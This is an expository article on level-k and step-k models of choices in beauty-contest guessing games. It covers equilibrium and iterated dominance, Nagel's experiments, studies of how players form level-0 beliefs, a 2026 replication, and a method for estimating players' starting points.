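# Level-k and step-k models fitted to choices in beauty-contest games

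## The guessing game and its equilibrium

In a beauty-contest game, or guessing game, every player picks a number from a fixed interval, usually 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to a stated fraction of the average wins a prize. When the fraction is below 1, game theory predicts that everyone will pick 0. First-time players almost never do, so the game has become a standard tool for studying how many steps ahead people reason. Level-k and step-k models are the best-known descriptions of how choices differ from this prediction. Both assume that a player takes a few steps of reasoning from some starting point and then stops, whereas the argument for 0 requires infinitely many steps.

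Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, trace the guessing game to a contest that Ledoux ran in 1981 with 2,898 players. The economist Rosemarie Nagel came across the game in a game-theory class, where the teacher used it as a demonstration, and then studied it in laboratory experiments.

### Rules and a worked round

The usual laboratory version follows *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). All players choose a number between 0 and 100 at the same time, without talking to one another. The target is the average of these numbers multiplied by p, a fraction that everybody knows in advance. The player closest to the target wins a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the winning number. Players who tie for closest split the sum, and the rest get nothing.

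Suppose p is 2/3 and five players guess 12, 25, 33, 48 and 62. The average is 36, so the target number is 24, and the player who guessed 25 wins.

Suppose the player who guessed 62 had known the other four guesses. A guess of 20 would have lowered the average to 27.6 and the target to 18.4, which is closer to 20 than to 12 or 25. Any number strictly between 12 and 25 would have won the whole prize. Each of those numbers is a best response to the other four guesses, meaning a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the player believes the others will do.

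A player's own guess also moves the target slightly. If a player in a group of n expects the others' guesses to average m, the guess that exactly hits the target is p(n − 1)m/(n − p), a little less than pm. In a group of 16 with p = 2/3 and m = 50, this guess is 32.6, while pm is 33.3. Nagel, whose groups had 15 to 18 members, saw no sign that players make this correction, and researchers usually treat p times the expected average as the best response.

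### Why everyone at 0 is an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody can gain by changing alone. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in games, recommend also reading it as a statement that players are rational and have correct beliefs about one another. Correct beliefs are a strong assumption when people have never played the game before.

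When p is below 1, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium. The average and the target are both 0, so all players share the prize. A player who alone chooses a higher number raises the target by only a small part of that number, so the players still at 0 are closer to the target and that player loses.

No other combination of guesses is an equilibrium. If all five players guess 30, the target is 20 and each collects a fifth of the prize. One of them could take the whole prize by guessing 29 instead, which would lower the target to about 19.9. Nagel's proof generalises this. If the highest number chosen in a supposed equilibrium is above 0, p times the average must lie below it, and whoever chose it would have a better chance of winning with a smaller number.

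This proof shows that 0 is the only equilibrium, but not how a player might arrive at it. Game theorists use dominance to explain that. One choice weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. (It strictly dominates the other if it always does better.) With p = 2/3, the average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. A guess of 80 is therefore always above the target, and 66.7 is always closer. The dominance is only weak because both guesses often lose, for example when everyone else guesses around 20.

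When p is 2/3, a rational player has no reason to guess above 66.7. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects no guess above 66.7, so the target can't exceed 44.4 and the player has no reason to guess higher than that. If the player also believes that the others believe everyone is rational, the limit falls to 29.6. This repeated elimination of guesses is called iterated dominance. After k rounds, the highest remaining guess is 100 times p to the power k, so the limit falls much faster when p is small.

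| Rounds of striking out | Highest guess left, p = 1/2 | Highest guess left, p = 2/3 | Highest guess left, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 44.4 | 81 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 19.8 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 34.9 |

The ceiling gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it in a finite number of rounds. Reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Crawford and colleagues consider this a relatively good justification of equilibrium, because in many games players must also know what the others believe. Still, doubt at any one step is enough to make a guess above 0 reasonable.

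Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, illustrate the same logic with a location problem. Developers choose where to build resorts along a thin country 1,000 miles long, whose natural attractions are all at the northern tip, mile 0. The government will then build an airport at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and the resort nearest the airport will get extra visitors. Including the attractions moves the average north. With four resorts and two attractions, for instance, the airport's distance from the tip is 2/3 of the resorts' average distance. Every developer therefore wants to be somewhat north of the others, and in equilibrium they all build at the tip.

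### Whole numbers, and p above 1

The prediction depends on whether players may use decimals. If only whole numbers are allowed and p is 2/3, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, because the target is 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so nobody gains by switching to 0. Seel and Tsakas show that in a large group, 0 and 1 are the only guesses that survive iterated dominance. More equilibria appear as p approaches 1. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, note that with p = 0.9 a group could settle on any whole number from 0 to 4. At 4 the target is 3.6, and 4 is still the nearest whole number. When p is 2/3, analyses of the guesses lose little by ignoring the extra equilibrium, but a player who chooses 1 in a whole-number game has not fallen short of equilibrium.

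The equilibria also depend on the size of p. When p is above 1, the target lies above the average, so players want to choose higher numbers than the rest. Everyone choosing 100 is then an equilibrium. With p = 4/3, the target would be 133, above the highest allowed choice, so anyone who chose a lower number would be further from it. Everyone choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because 4/3 of 0 is 0. If one player in a group of 15 moves from 0 to 10, the average rises to 0.67 and the target to 0.89, so that player loses to the fourteen who stayed at 0.

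When p is below 1, iterated dominance works because the highest possible target is lower than the highest guess. When p is above 1, it would need the lowest possible target to be higher than the lowest guess, but both are 0. Nagel finds that if 2p is smaller than the number of players, no guess is dominated and the only equilibria are everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100. Seel and Tsakas find the same threshold for whole numbers. Every guess survives if p is between 1 and half the number of players, and only the highest survives if p is larger.

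The difficulty disappears if the interval starts above 0. Ho and colleagues also used the interval from 100 to 200. With p = 1.3, the target on that interval is at least 130, which rules out every choice below 130. If everyone chooses at least 130, the target is at least 169, and if everyone chooses at least 169, it is above 200. Three rounds of elimination therefore leave only 200.

### Two players

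The two-player game with p below 1 is much easier than the game with more players, because 0 weakly dominates every other guess. The average of two numbers lies halfway between them, so multiplying it by p gives a target closer to the lower number. The lower guess therefore always wins. Since nobody can guess below 0, a player who chooses 0 either wins outright or ties with the other player at 0.

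With two players, eliminating dominated guesses takes one round and requires no beliefs about the other player. *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) stresses this contrast with larger groups. With three or more players, 0 can lose. If the other two guess 10 and 90, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, so the player who guessed 10 wins. A guess of 20 would make the target 26.7 and win. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) observes that in a three-player game, a clever player wants to guess between the other two when they are far enough apart.

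The contrast is useful because a positive guess in a large group has two possible explanations. The player may have worked out that 0 is the equilibrium but doubt that the others have, or may not have worked it out. Only the second explanation is possible in the two-player game, because a player who understands that game should choose 0 whatever the opponent chooses. Grosskopf and Nagel had 132 first-year students who had not seen the guessing game before play the two-player version, and 13 of them chose 0 in the first round. This is strong evidence that most beginners do not look for dominant choices, but weaker evidence about why someone made a particular guess in a large group, where doubts about other people are often justified.

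### Keynes's contest

The name "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preference. A shrewd competitor would think about what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and Keynes believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this.

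Keynes's contest corresponds to a guessing game with p = 1. Nagel explains that an experiment with this game cannot distinguish degrees of reasoning, because someone who expects an average of 50 should guess 50, and so should someone who expects the others to reason that way, and so on. With p = 2/3, the same reasoning produces 33.3, then 22.2, then 14.8, so each further step gives a different guess. A second problem with p = 1 is that theory gives no single prediction to test, because with more than two players any number that everyone chooses is an equilibrium.

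### The puzzle in the data

For p = 2/3, first-round play contradicts the equilibrium prediction of 0. Camerer and colleagues put the usual group average between 20 and 35 (Nagel's first-round average, 36.73, is just above that range). The result also holds with larger prizes and more time to think. Nagel and colleagues compared contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Nearly 8,000 readers took part. They had at least a week to decide and could win prizes such as business-class flights or several hundred dollars. The averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7, so the equilibrium guess lost in all three.

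People who know the equilibrium may still choose another number. According to Grosskopf and Nagel, almost half of the newspaper entrants who sent comments argued that 0 was the equilibrium, and 80% of those chose another number because they expected that some people would not pick 0. Most of them still guessed too low, below 10. People who send comments are probably more reflective than other entrants, so these proportions are a poor guide to entrants in general.

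When the same group plays repeatedly, the average falls close to 0 over several rounds. Equilibrium therefore predicts fairly well where choices are heading, although it predicts first-round choices badly.

A model of the game therefore has to explain two things. The first is how people guess in the first round, when they know nothing about one another and can rely only on their own reasoning. The model has to reproduce the whole distribution of these guesses, including any numbers on which they cluster, and not just the average. An average of 30 could come from a crowd in which everybody guesses about 30 or from one in which half guess 0 and half guess 60, and these would suggest very different ways of thinking.

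A model must also account for how guesses change from round to round, once players have seen the last average, the last target and whether they won. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict how fast guesses fall, and jumping straight to 0 would usually be a mistake. If the average falls from 36 in one round to 24 in the next, the target in the second of those rounds is 16, and a player who guesses 0 will almost certainly lose to someone nearer. A model that fits the first round well can't simply be repeated for later ones. A player who always took two steps down from 50 would guess 22.2 in every round, so to fit the later rounds a model has to let either the starting point or the number of steps change.

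## The step-k rule and the first experiments

Nagel's model of the first round has two parts: a number from which players start, and the number of steps they take from it. The starting number, or reference point, is 50. Each step multiplies it by p, so a player who takes k steps guesses

50 × p^k.

Nagel (1993), in *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*, first set out a step-k theory, in which players fall into types who reason for a finite number of steps.

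| Steps taken | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 100 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 100 |

With p = 4/3, the third step would give 118.5, which is above the maximum of 100, so players who take three or more steps all choose 100.

The rule contains nothing a researcher can adjust to suit a particular group, so it is easy to refute. If people picked favourite numbers, the most common guesses would stay the same when p changed. If they follow the rule and take one or two steps, the common guesses should be near 25 and 12.5 when p is 1/2, near 33.3 and 22.2 when p is 2/3, and above 50 when p is 4/3.

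### The rule and the belief behind it

The step-k rule describes only which number a player chooses. The level-k model adds a belief that would make the choice sensible. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. A level-1 player therefore expects an average of 50 and guesses 50p. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 50p, so the expected average is 50p and the player guesses 50p².

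Nagel gives two reasons why a level-1 player might expect an average of 50. Level-0 players might choose at random and so average about 50, or they might choose 50 because it stands out as the middle of the interval. Both reasons lead to the same prediction for level 1, and Nagel did not ask subjects which they had in mind.

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, call level-k players rational in the sense that they choose a best response to some belief. The belief itself is usually wrong. If a group contains players at levels 1, 2 and 3, all of them are mistaken about the others, and none of them expects to meet an equal. (The best-response part has its critics too: Breitmoser, in *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games*, argues that p times the expected average is not generally the best reply.)

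A guess that fits the step-k rule does not show that the player held the matching belief. With p = 2/3, a guess of 22 could come from a level-2 player who expects everybody else to choose 33, or from someone who expects half of the others to choose 50 and the other half about 17, which also average about 33.

A player can also arrive at 22.2 through iterated dominance. A player who notices that nobody should guess above 66.7, but has no idea what the others will do below that limit, might expect an average of 33.3 and guess two-thirds of that, 22.2. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, show that the two kinds of reasoning give the same guess at every step when p is below 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 100. After k − 1 rounds of eliminating dominated guesses, the midpoint of the remaining guesses is 50 × p^(k − 1), and multiplying by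 p gives 50 × p^k, the level-k guess.

Researchers can tell the two ways of thinking apart only in other games, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 students play 16 two-player guessing games with varying limits and multipliers, in which the rules give different guesses. For 43 of the students, the guesses matched one rule almost exactly in at least seven games. Of these students, 35 matched a level-k rule, 8 matched equilibrium and none matched a dominance rule. This result makes the level-k reading of the peaks in Nagel's game more plausible, although the evidence comes from different people playing a different kind of game.

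### The experiment

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 subjects each, and nobody could take part in more than one. Three sessions used p = 1/2, four used p = 2/3 and three used p = 4/3. Nagel chose 1/2 because it is easy to calculate with, 2/3 because it can distinguish a starting point of 50 from one of 100, and 4/3 to see what happens when p is above 1.

The subjects sat far apart in a large classroom. Each had an instruction sheet, a response card for every round and a sheet for optional written comments on their choices. The experimenter read the instructions aloud and answered questions about the rules. According to Nagel and colleagues, the subjects in the sessions with p = 2/3 were undergraduates at the University of Bonn and had about five minutes to think.

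Each group played four rounds and knew this from the start. After every round the experimenter wrote all the guesses, their average and the target on the blackboard without naming the players. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13 at the time, and everybody got 5 marks for coming. With 15 to 18 players competing for one prize, each could expect to win a little over 1 mark a round on average, so the incentive to think hard was modest.

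Because the same people played together again in later rounds, a subject might in principle have used the first guess to influence the others. Costa-Gomes and Crawford consider this implausible in groups of this size and treat the first-round guesses as if the game were played only once.

### First-round guesses

| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Subjects | 48 | 67 | 51 |
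| Average guess | 27.05 | 36.73 | 60.12 |
| p times the average | 13.5 | 24.5 | 80.2 |
| Step 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Step 2 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 |

The guesses rose with p. Nagel compared the distributions with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be larger than in another. The p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 sessions differed at the 0.1% significance level, and the p = 2/3 and p = 4/3 sessions differed at the 0.01% level. Most guesses were below 50 when p was below 1 and above 50 when p was 4/3. Choosing at random or picking a fixed favourite number would not produce this pattern.

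Nobody guessed the equilibrium, 0, in the sessions with p = 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% guessed below 10. With p = 4/3, only 10% chose 99, 100 or 1, the numbers at or next to the two equilibria.

Dominated guesses were also rare. When p was 1/2, 6% of subjects guessed above 50, and when p was 2/3, 10% guessed above 67. Most subjects may have worked out that such guesses make no sense. They may equally have started from 50 and moved down, which would keep them out of the dominated region even if they didn't know it existed. Nagel leaves both explanations open.

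Results varied a good deal between groups. The three sessions with p = 1/2 had averages of 23.7, 33.2 and 24.2, and medians of 17, 30 and 14. A few high guesses raised the averages above the medians. In a group of 16, one or two guesses of 90 can change the target noticeably.

### Testing for clusters

All but four of the subjects chose whole numbers, which cannot exactly equal a step such as 22.2. To test the rule, Nagel therefore had to decide how close a guess must be to a step to count as belonging to it. She drew a neighbourhood around each step, from 50 × p^(k + 1/4) to 50 × p^(k − 1/4), and rounded the limits to whole numbers. The gaps between neighbourhoods are called interim intervals.

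Because of the quarter in the exponent, each neighbourhood extends a quarter of a step in both directions. Each step multiplies by p, so neighbourhoods are wider at high numbers than at low ones. With p = 2/3, the step-1 neighbourhood covers eight whole numbers and the step-3 neighbourhood covers four. On a logarithmic scale the neighbourhoods and the interim intervals are about equally wide, so neither has a built-in advantage on that scale.

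| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around step 0 | 42–50 | 45–50 | 50–54 |
| Around step 1 | 21–30 | 30–37 | 62–72 |
| Around step 2 | 11–15 | 20–25 | 83–92 |
| Around step 3 | 5–7 | 13–16 | 98–100 |

When p was 1/2 or 2/3, almost half of all guesses fell in the neighbourhood of step 1 or step 2, with few in the gap between them. These neighbourhoods contain only about 15 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, so evenly spread guesses would land there about 15% of the time. For all three values of p, only 6% to 10% of guesses were at step 3 or beyond.

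Comparing the guesses with an even spread from 0 to 100 is too weak a test, because any model in which people guess fairly low would beat the even spread. Nagel used a stricter test, which counted only the guesses between step 0 and step 3. If these guesses were scattered at random, the share inside the neighbourhoods should equal the share of that range the neighbourhoods cover. A binomial test gives the probability that chance alone would put at least as many guesses inside the neighbourhoods as were observed. The clustering was significant at the 1% level for two values of p and at the 5% level for the third.

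This is good evidence that guesses bunch, but it is weaker for p = 2/3 than it looks, because many people like round numbers. Of the eight multiples of five between 13 and 50, all but 40 are inside a neighbourhood. The gap between steps 1 and 2 consists of 26, 27, 28 and 29, which people who favour round numbers would avoid whether or not they reasoned in steps. Someone who picked a low round number without thinking about the other players would usually count as a step-k player.

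The sessions with p = 1/2 don't have this problem. Only six of the ten multiples of five from 5 to 50 fall inside a neighbourhood (10, 20, 35 and 40 are in the gaps), about the same proportion as for whole numbers in general, so a taste for round numbers would do little to favour the neighbourhoods. The same is roughly true for p = 4/3, where 55, 60, 75, 80 and 95 are in the gaps. The case for the rule therefore rests more on the clusters moving with p than on the result for any single value.

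Nagel judged that the written comments also support the model. They are useful because subjects wrote them during the experiment, but subjects could leave the sheet blank, and people asked to explain a number they have just chosen may make their reasoning sound neater than it was.

### Whether players start at 50 or at 100

Iterated dominance starts from 100, whereas the step-k rule starts from 50. A player who stops after k rounds of elimination and chooses the highest remaining guess would therefore pick 100 × p^k. Nagel tested whether starting from 100 fits the guesses as well as starting from 50.

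With p = 1/2, the guesses do not distinguish a starting point of 50 from one of 100. The steps from 100 are 50, 25 and 12.5, and a player who starts at 50 reaches each of these numbers in one fewer step. A guess of 25 could therefore be one step from 50 or two from 100.

With p = 2/3, none of the steps from 100 (66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8) is also a step from 50. Nagel found that guesses did not concentrate only around the steps from 100. The two sequences are easiest to tell apart at the top, where just 6% of subjects chose 66 or 67. They are harder to tell apart further down, because 30 and 20, the rounded third and fourth steps from 100, also fall in the neighbourhoods of steps 1 and 2 from 50. With 67 subjects, it is hard to distinguish a cluster at 30 from one at 33.

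Peaks are easier to see in larger samples. In the three newspaper contests, also with p = 2/3, Nagel and colleagues found that the most popular numbers were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium choices of 0 or 1. The step-k rule predicts the peaks at 33 and 22 if players start from 50.

The sessions with p = 4/3 provide the most direct test of whether players start at 100. A player who starts at 100 and multiplies by 4/3 stays at 100, the highest choice allowed, so this starting point can't explain the clusters below 100. Nagel concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most subjects.

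These sessions also help distinguish level-k players from those who eliminate dominated guesses and then expect the average to be the midpoint of the remaining range. With p = 4/3 and groups of this size, no guess is dominated, so a player of the second kind would expect an average of 50 and guess 66.7, however many rounds of elimination he or she was willing to carry out. Only level-k reasoning leads to 88.9, which is the best response to guesses of 66.7. Nagel reports that guesses were concentrated mainly near 50p and 50p² for all three values of p, so the guesses around 88.9 are some evidence for level-k reasoning over this form of dominance reasoning.

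The number 50 probably serves as the starting point because it is the midpoint of a limited interval. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) let subjects choose any number, positive or negative. First guesses were closer to the equilibrium of 0 than in the usual game. Subjects may not have reasoned further, because without limits there is no midpoint and 0 is the obvious starting point, so players at every level would choose 0. The experiment also paid subjects by their distance from the target instead of giving one prize to the closest, but the paper cites earlier work in which this change did not affect behaviour.

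### Why two steps did well

In the sessions with p below 1, step 2 was close to the choice that would have won. Across all sessions with p = 1/2, the best guess was about 13.5, and nearly 30% of subjects guessed in the neighbourhood of step 2, more than in any other neighbourhood. With p = 2/3, the best guess was about 25, at the upper edge of the step-2 neighbourhood, where about 25% of the guesses fell. Nagel infers that many subjects played approximately optimally, given what the others did.

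The winning number was close to step 2 for both values of p because the average guess was close to step 1 (27.05 against 25 for p = 1/2, and 36.73 against 33.3 for p = 2/3). The average was near step 1 because guesses at steps 1 and 2 mixed with a smaller number of much higher ones, not because everyone took one step. With p = 2/3, a level-2 player who expected everyone else to guess 33 was therefore nearly right about the average, though wrong about the individual guesses.

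The match was also partly luck. In the sessions with p = 4/3, the average of 60.12 gives a target of about 80, which falls between step 1 and step 2. Even when p was below 1, the target varied from group to group, from 11.9 to 16.6 in the sessions with p = 1/2 and from 21.9 to 26.5 in those with p = 2/3. How well two steps works therefore depends on who else is playing, so its success is no reason to think that people who took two steps understood the others better than people who took one or three.

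### Guesses between the steps

Even where the step-k rule does best, it accounts for little more than half of the guesses. With p below 1, almost half are near step 1 or 2 and at most a tenth are at step 3 or beyond. The rest, over 40%, are near 50, between the steps or above 50. The rule can count a guess near 50 as step 0, but it doesn't explain a guess of 41 or 75.

The interval test cannot fill this gap, because it only compares the number of guesses inside the neighbourhoods with the number outside. A person who guessed 28 with p = 2/3 might have aimed at 33 and allowed for a few lower guesses, aimed at 22 and allowed for a few higher ones, or picked 28 because it was a birthday. The step-k rule predicts exact points and does not model error, so it assigns 28 zero probability. For the same reason, its fit can't be compared with that of a model that spreads its predictions over the whole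 interval.

Nagel and colleagues count it as a drawback that the method fixes the centres of the neighbourhoods at 50 × p^k in advance instead of estimating them from the guesses. If the guesses actually clustered around 35 and 24, many would still fall inside 30–37 and 20–25, and the test could come out significant although the centres were wrong. The width of a quarter of a step is also a convention. A narrower neighbourhood would move some subjects from step 1 or 2 into the unexplained group even if their guesses stayed the same.

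## What level-0 players do

Nagel's neighbourhoods are in the right places only if players start at 50. The starting point comes from level 0, the non-strategic behaviour at the bottom of the level-k hierarchy, which the researcher must specify. Each higher level's choice is p times the choice of the level below, so with p = 2/3, changing the starting point changes the choice at every level in the same proportion.

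| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 60 | 40 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| 75 | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

All three guesses calculated from a starting point of 60 fall in the gaps between Nagel's neighbourhoods. People who reasoned exactly as the level-k model describes, but started from 60, would therefore count as evidence against the model.

A start of 75 causes a different error, because the guesses match the wrong level. Someone who takes two steps from 75 guesses 33.3 and looks like a level-1 player, and someone who takes one step from 33.3 guesses 22.2 and looks like a level-2 player. With p = 2/3, getting the start wrong by a factor of 1.5 shifts the apparent level by exactly one. That factor is 2 when p is 1/2 but only 1.11 when p is 0.9, so the levels that researchers infer from guesses are least reliable when p is close to 1.

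In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) list three things that determine the level a researcher observes: what the player believes level-0 players do, how far the player expects others to reason, and how many steps the player is capable of. Researchers cannot separate the three from a single guess.

Level 0 can refer to real people who choose without thinking about the others, or to a level-1 player's belief that others choose this way. Only the belief affects level-1 players' guesses, which depend on the average they expect, whether or not anybody is choosing at random.

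Real level-0 players matter because their guesses enter the average. If everyone in a group guesses 25, the target is 16.7. If a fifth of the group instead makes guesses that average 50, the target rises to 20. A model of the whole distribution of guesses must also specify how many level-0 players there are and how their guesses are spread.

### People who guess without a plan

A person who picks numbers at random will sometimes pick 33, so a final guess does not reliably identify a level-0 player. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, recorded guesses while people were still thinking. Sixty students at New York University had three minutes to guess two-thirds of the average of the numbers eight other students had chosen a few days before. They chose whole numbers from 1 to 100 and could switch as often as they liked. The computer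 then picked a second at random, and a student won $10 if the number selected at that second was closer to the target than the eight earlier guesses. This gave students a reason to keep their best guess on the screen at all times.

In this game, 64 always does at least as well as any higher number. Agranov and colleagues classed students as naive if they chose a number above 64 at any point from the fortieth second on, and 46.7% of students did. The naive students' choices averaged 51.6 over the three minutes, and they spent about a third of the time above 64, roughly what random choice would produce. The other students averaged 33.6 and lowered their choices as time passed. Only about 10% of all students finished above 64, so most of the naive group could not have been identified from final choices alone.

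The average of 51.6 is weaker evidence for a start of 50 than it seems, because the researchers selected these students for having chosen a high number. The naive students also switched numbers 51 times on average, compared with 9 for the others. The researchers say they cannot rule out that some of the naive students were spreading their bets over several numbers because they were unsure of the target.

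### Messages between team-mates

Another way to find out where people's reasoning starts is to give them an incentive to explain it. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) did this by having two people share one guess. Penczynski describes the procedure in *Persuasion* (2015), a later paper on the same data. The 84 participants, mainly undergraduates at Royal Holloway, University of London, played with p = 2/3 in anonymous teams of two. Each partner typed a suggested number and a message of any length, and the computer exchanged them. Each then entered a final number, and the computer picked one of the two at random as the team's guess. The winning team shared £20.

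The partner's number has an even chance of counting, so a player with a good argument gains by explaining it. Both partners write their messages before reading the other's, so each message contains only the writer's own reasoning. In one team, a participant suggested 77 and admitted there was no logic behind it. The partner suggested 23, expecting the other teams to choose small numbers, perhaps 30 to 40. After the exchange they entered 27 and 25.

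Two research assistants first read the messages without the suggested numbers. For each writer they noted the level-0 belief, if there was one, and a lower bound, which is the lowest level consistent with the message. A level-0 belief is a starting assumption about how others will play that the writer has not derived from strategic reasoning. The assistants then looked at the suggested numbers and noted an upper bound, which is the highest level consistent with both the message and the number. Suppose somebody writes that the others will average 50 and that the team should go lower, and suggests 22. The lower bound would be 1 and the upper bound 2. The lower bound was 0 only if the message contained no strategic reasoning, for example if the writer picked a number by taste.

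The coding seems reliable. Six more assistants repeated it, and at least six of the eight readers chose the same lower bound for 90% of the 78 non-empty messages.

Of the 84 messages, 36 contained level-0 beliefs, and 21 of these beliefs were exactly 50. Burchardi and Penczynski concluded that the beliefs did not differ significantly from 50, and estimated that about a third of the participants played non-strategically.

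### The 2026 replication

In August 2026, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues published the first replication, *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, with 72 students at the University of Virginia.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 84 | 72 |
| Mean suggested number | 43.93 | 36.56 |
| Messages with a level-0 belief | 36 | 35 |
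| Mean level-0 belief | 55.28 | 57.57 |
| Standard deviation of these beliefs | 12.33 | 21.31 |
| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |
| Participants with both bounds at 0 | 17 (20%) | 11 (15%) |
| Their mean suggested number | 62.35 | 49.82 |

The Virginia students suggested lower numbers, and their mean was almost the same as Nagel's first-round average of 36.73. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two team experiments to different subject pools. The gap does not come only from the level-0 participants, because without them the averages are still about 39 in the original and 34 in the replication.

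The beliefs were much closer, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two distributions. They also found that both means are significantly above 50, although Burchardi and Penczynski had found no significant difference from 50 in the original data. The median was 50 in both samples, so the means exceed 50 because of the people who started elsewhere, who averaged about 63 in the original and 62 in the replication. A start of 50 therefore describes the typical writer fairly well but is slightly too low for the group as a whole.

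Burchardi and Penczynski had suggested that the announced fraction, 2/3, pulls beliefs upwards. The replication allows a rough check, because the same students then played with p = 1/3 and p = 1/2. If the fraction itself were the anchor, beliefs should have fallen below 50 when p was 1/3, but they averaged 54.27, compared with 52.37 when p was 1/2. The students had no feedback between games, but some may have carried over their starting point from the first, so the check is inconclusive.

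Whether level-0 people behave as others expect is harder to judge. Other students' beliefs about level-0 play did not differ significantly from the numbers that level-0 students suggested, in either the replication or the original. But only eleven students were at level 0 on any reading, and their suggestions had a standard deviation of 25. The 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 33 to 67, which is wide enough to include almost any plausible belief. Beliefs and behaviour also differed by 7 or 8 points in both experiments, but in opposite directions. In the 11–20 game, which the Virginia students also played, beliefs and level-0 behaviour did not match.

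The later games fit less well. With p = 1/2, the eight level-0 students suggested 24.25 on average, less than half of what the other students expected from level-0 players. With p = 1/3, there were only three level-0 students, who averaged 17. Wang and colleagues reasonably concentrate on the first game because students may have learned from it. Still, judging by the low numbers, people who write nothing strategic may react to the size of p. The usual assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly from 0 to 100 does not allow for this.

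Fewer than half of the participants in either experiment stated a starting point in their messages, and they may differ from the rest. Participants also wrote to persuade, and "the average will be 50" is an easy claim to defend, so some may have used it to justify a number they had reached another way. Even with the messages, the assistants settled on a single level for only 28 of the 72 students in Virginia.

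### Inferring starting points from guesses

Most guessing-game data come without messages, so researchers have tried to infer the starting point from the guesses. If a player's level k is known and p = 2/3, the starting point is the guess multiplied by (3/2)^k. In *Persuasion*, Penczynski applied this formula to all 84 participants, using the lower bounds on k from their messages, and obtained a mean starting point of 53.45, close to the mean of the stated beliefs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because for the 41 participants with a lower bound of 0, the formula returns the number they suggested.

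Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2021), in *Uncovering seeds*, estimate players' levels together with their seeds, the paper's term for the average choice a player expects from level-0 players. Their method covers generalised guessing games, in which players can have different targets and a target can include a fixed number. For example, player A might aim for the average of 10 and B's choice, while player B aims for the average of 40 and A's choice. In equilibrium, A chooses 20 and B chooses 30.

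The method assumes that players' seeds are unrelated to their levels. In the ordinary guessing game, the distribution of level-1 guesses is then a copy of the distribution of seeds, squeezed into the interval from 0 to 100p. Level-2 guesses are the same distribution squeezed into the interval from 0 to 100p², and so on. If f is the density of seeds, the density of level-k guesses is

f_k(x) = f(x / p^k) / p^k, for x between 0 and 100 × p^k.

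Ballester and colleagues build this into a finite mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of a few types whose shares the researcher estimates. All levels above 0 share one histogram of seeds, so they estimate only that histogram, a histogram of level-0 guesses and the share of each level. They allow levels up to 10 and give each histogram 50 bars.

The algorithm starts from arbitrary values and repeats two calculations:

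1. For every guess, it works out the probability that the guess came from each level, given the current shares and histograms.
2. It averages these probabilities to get new shares, and uses them as weights to redraw the histograms. With p = 2/3, a guess of 33.3 adds to the bar at 50 in proportion to the probability that it is a level-1 guess, and to the bar at 75 in proportion to the probability that it is a level-2 guess.

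It stops when the values barely change. The result can depend on the starting values, so the researchers ran it 1,000 times from random ones and averaged the results.

They applied it to 1,146 guesses by 191 people in an earlier experiment with six values of p. The seeds bunched at 100, 50, 40 and 80. The peak at 100 accounts for 24% of the guesses above level 0, or about 11% of all guesses, which is compatible with Nagel's conclusion that most subjects did not start from 100. The four peaks together account for only 21% of all guesses, because the algorithm put 55% at level 0.

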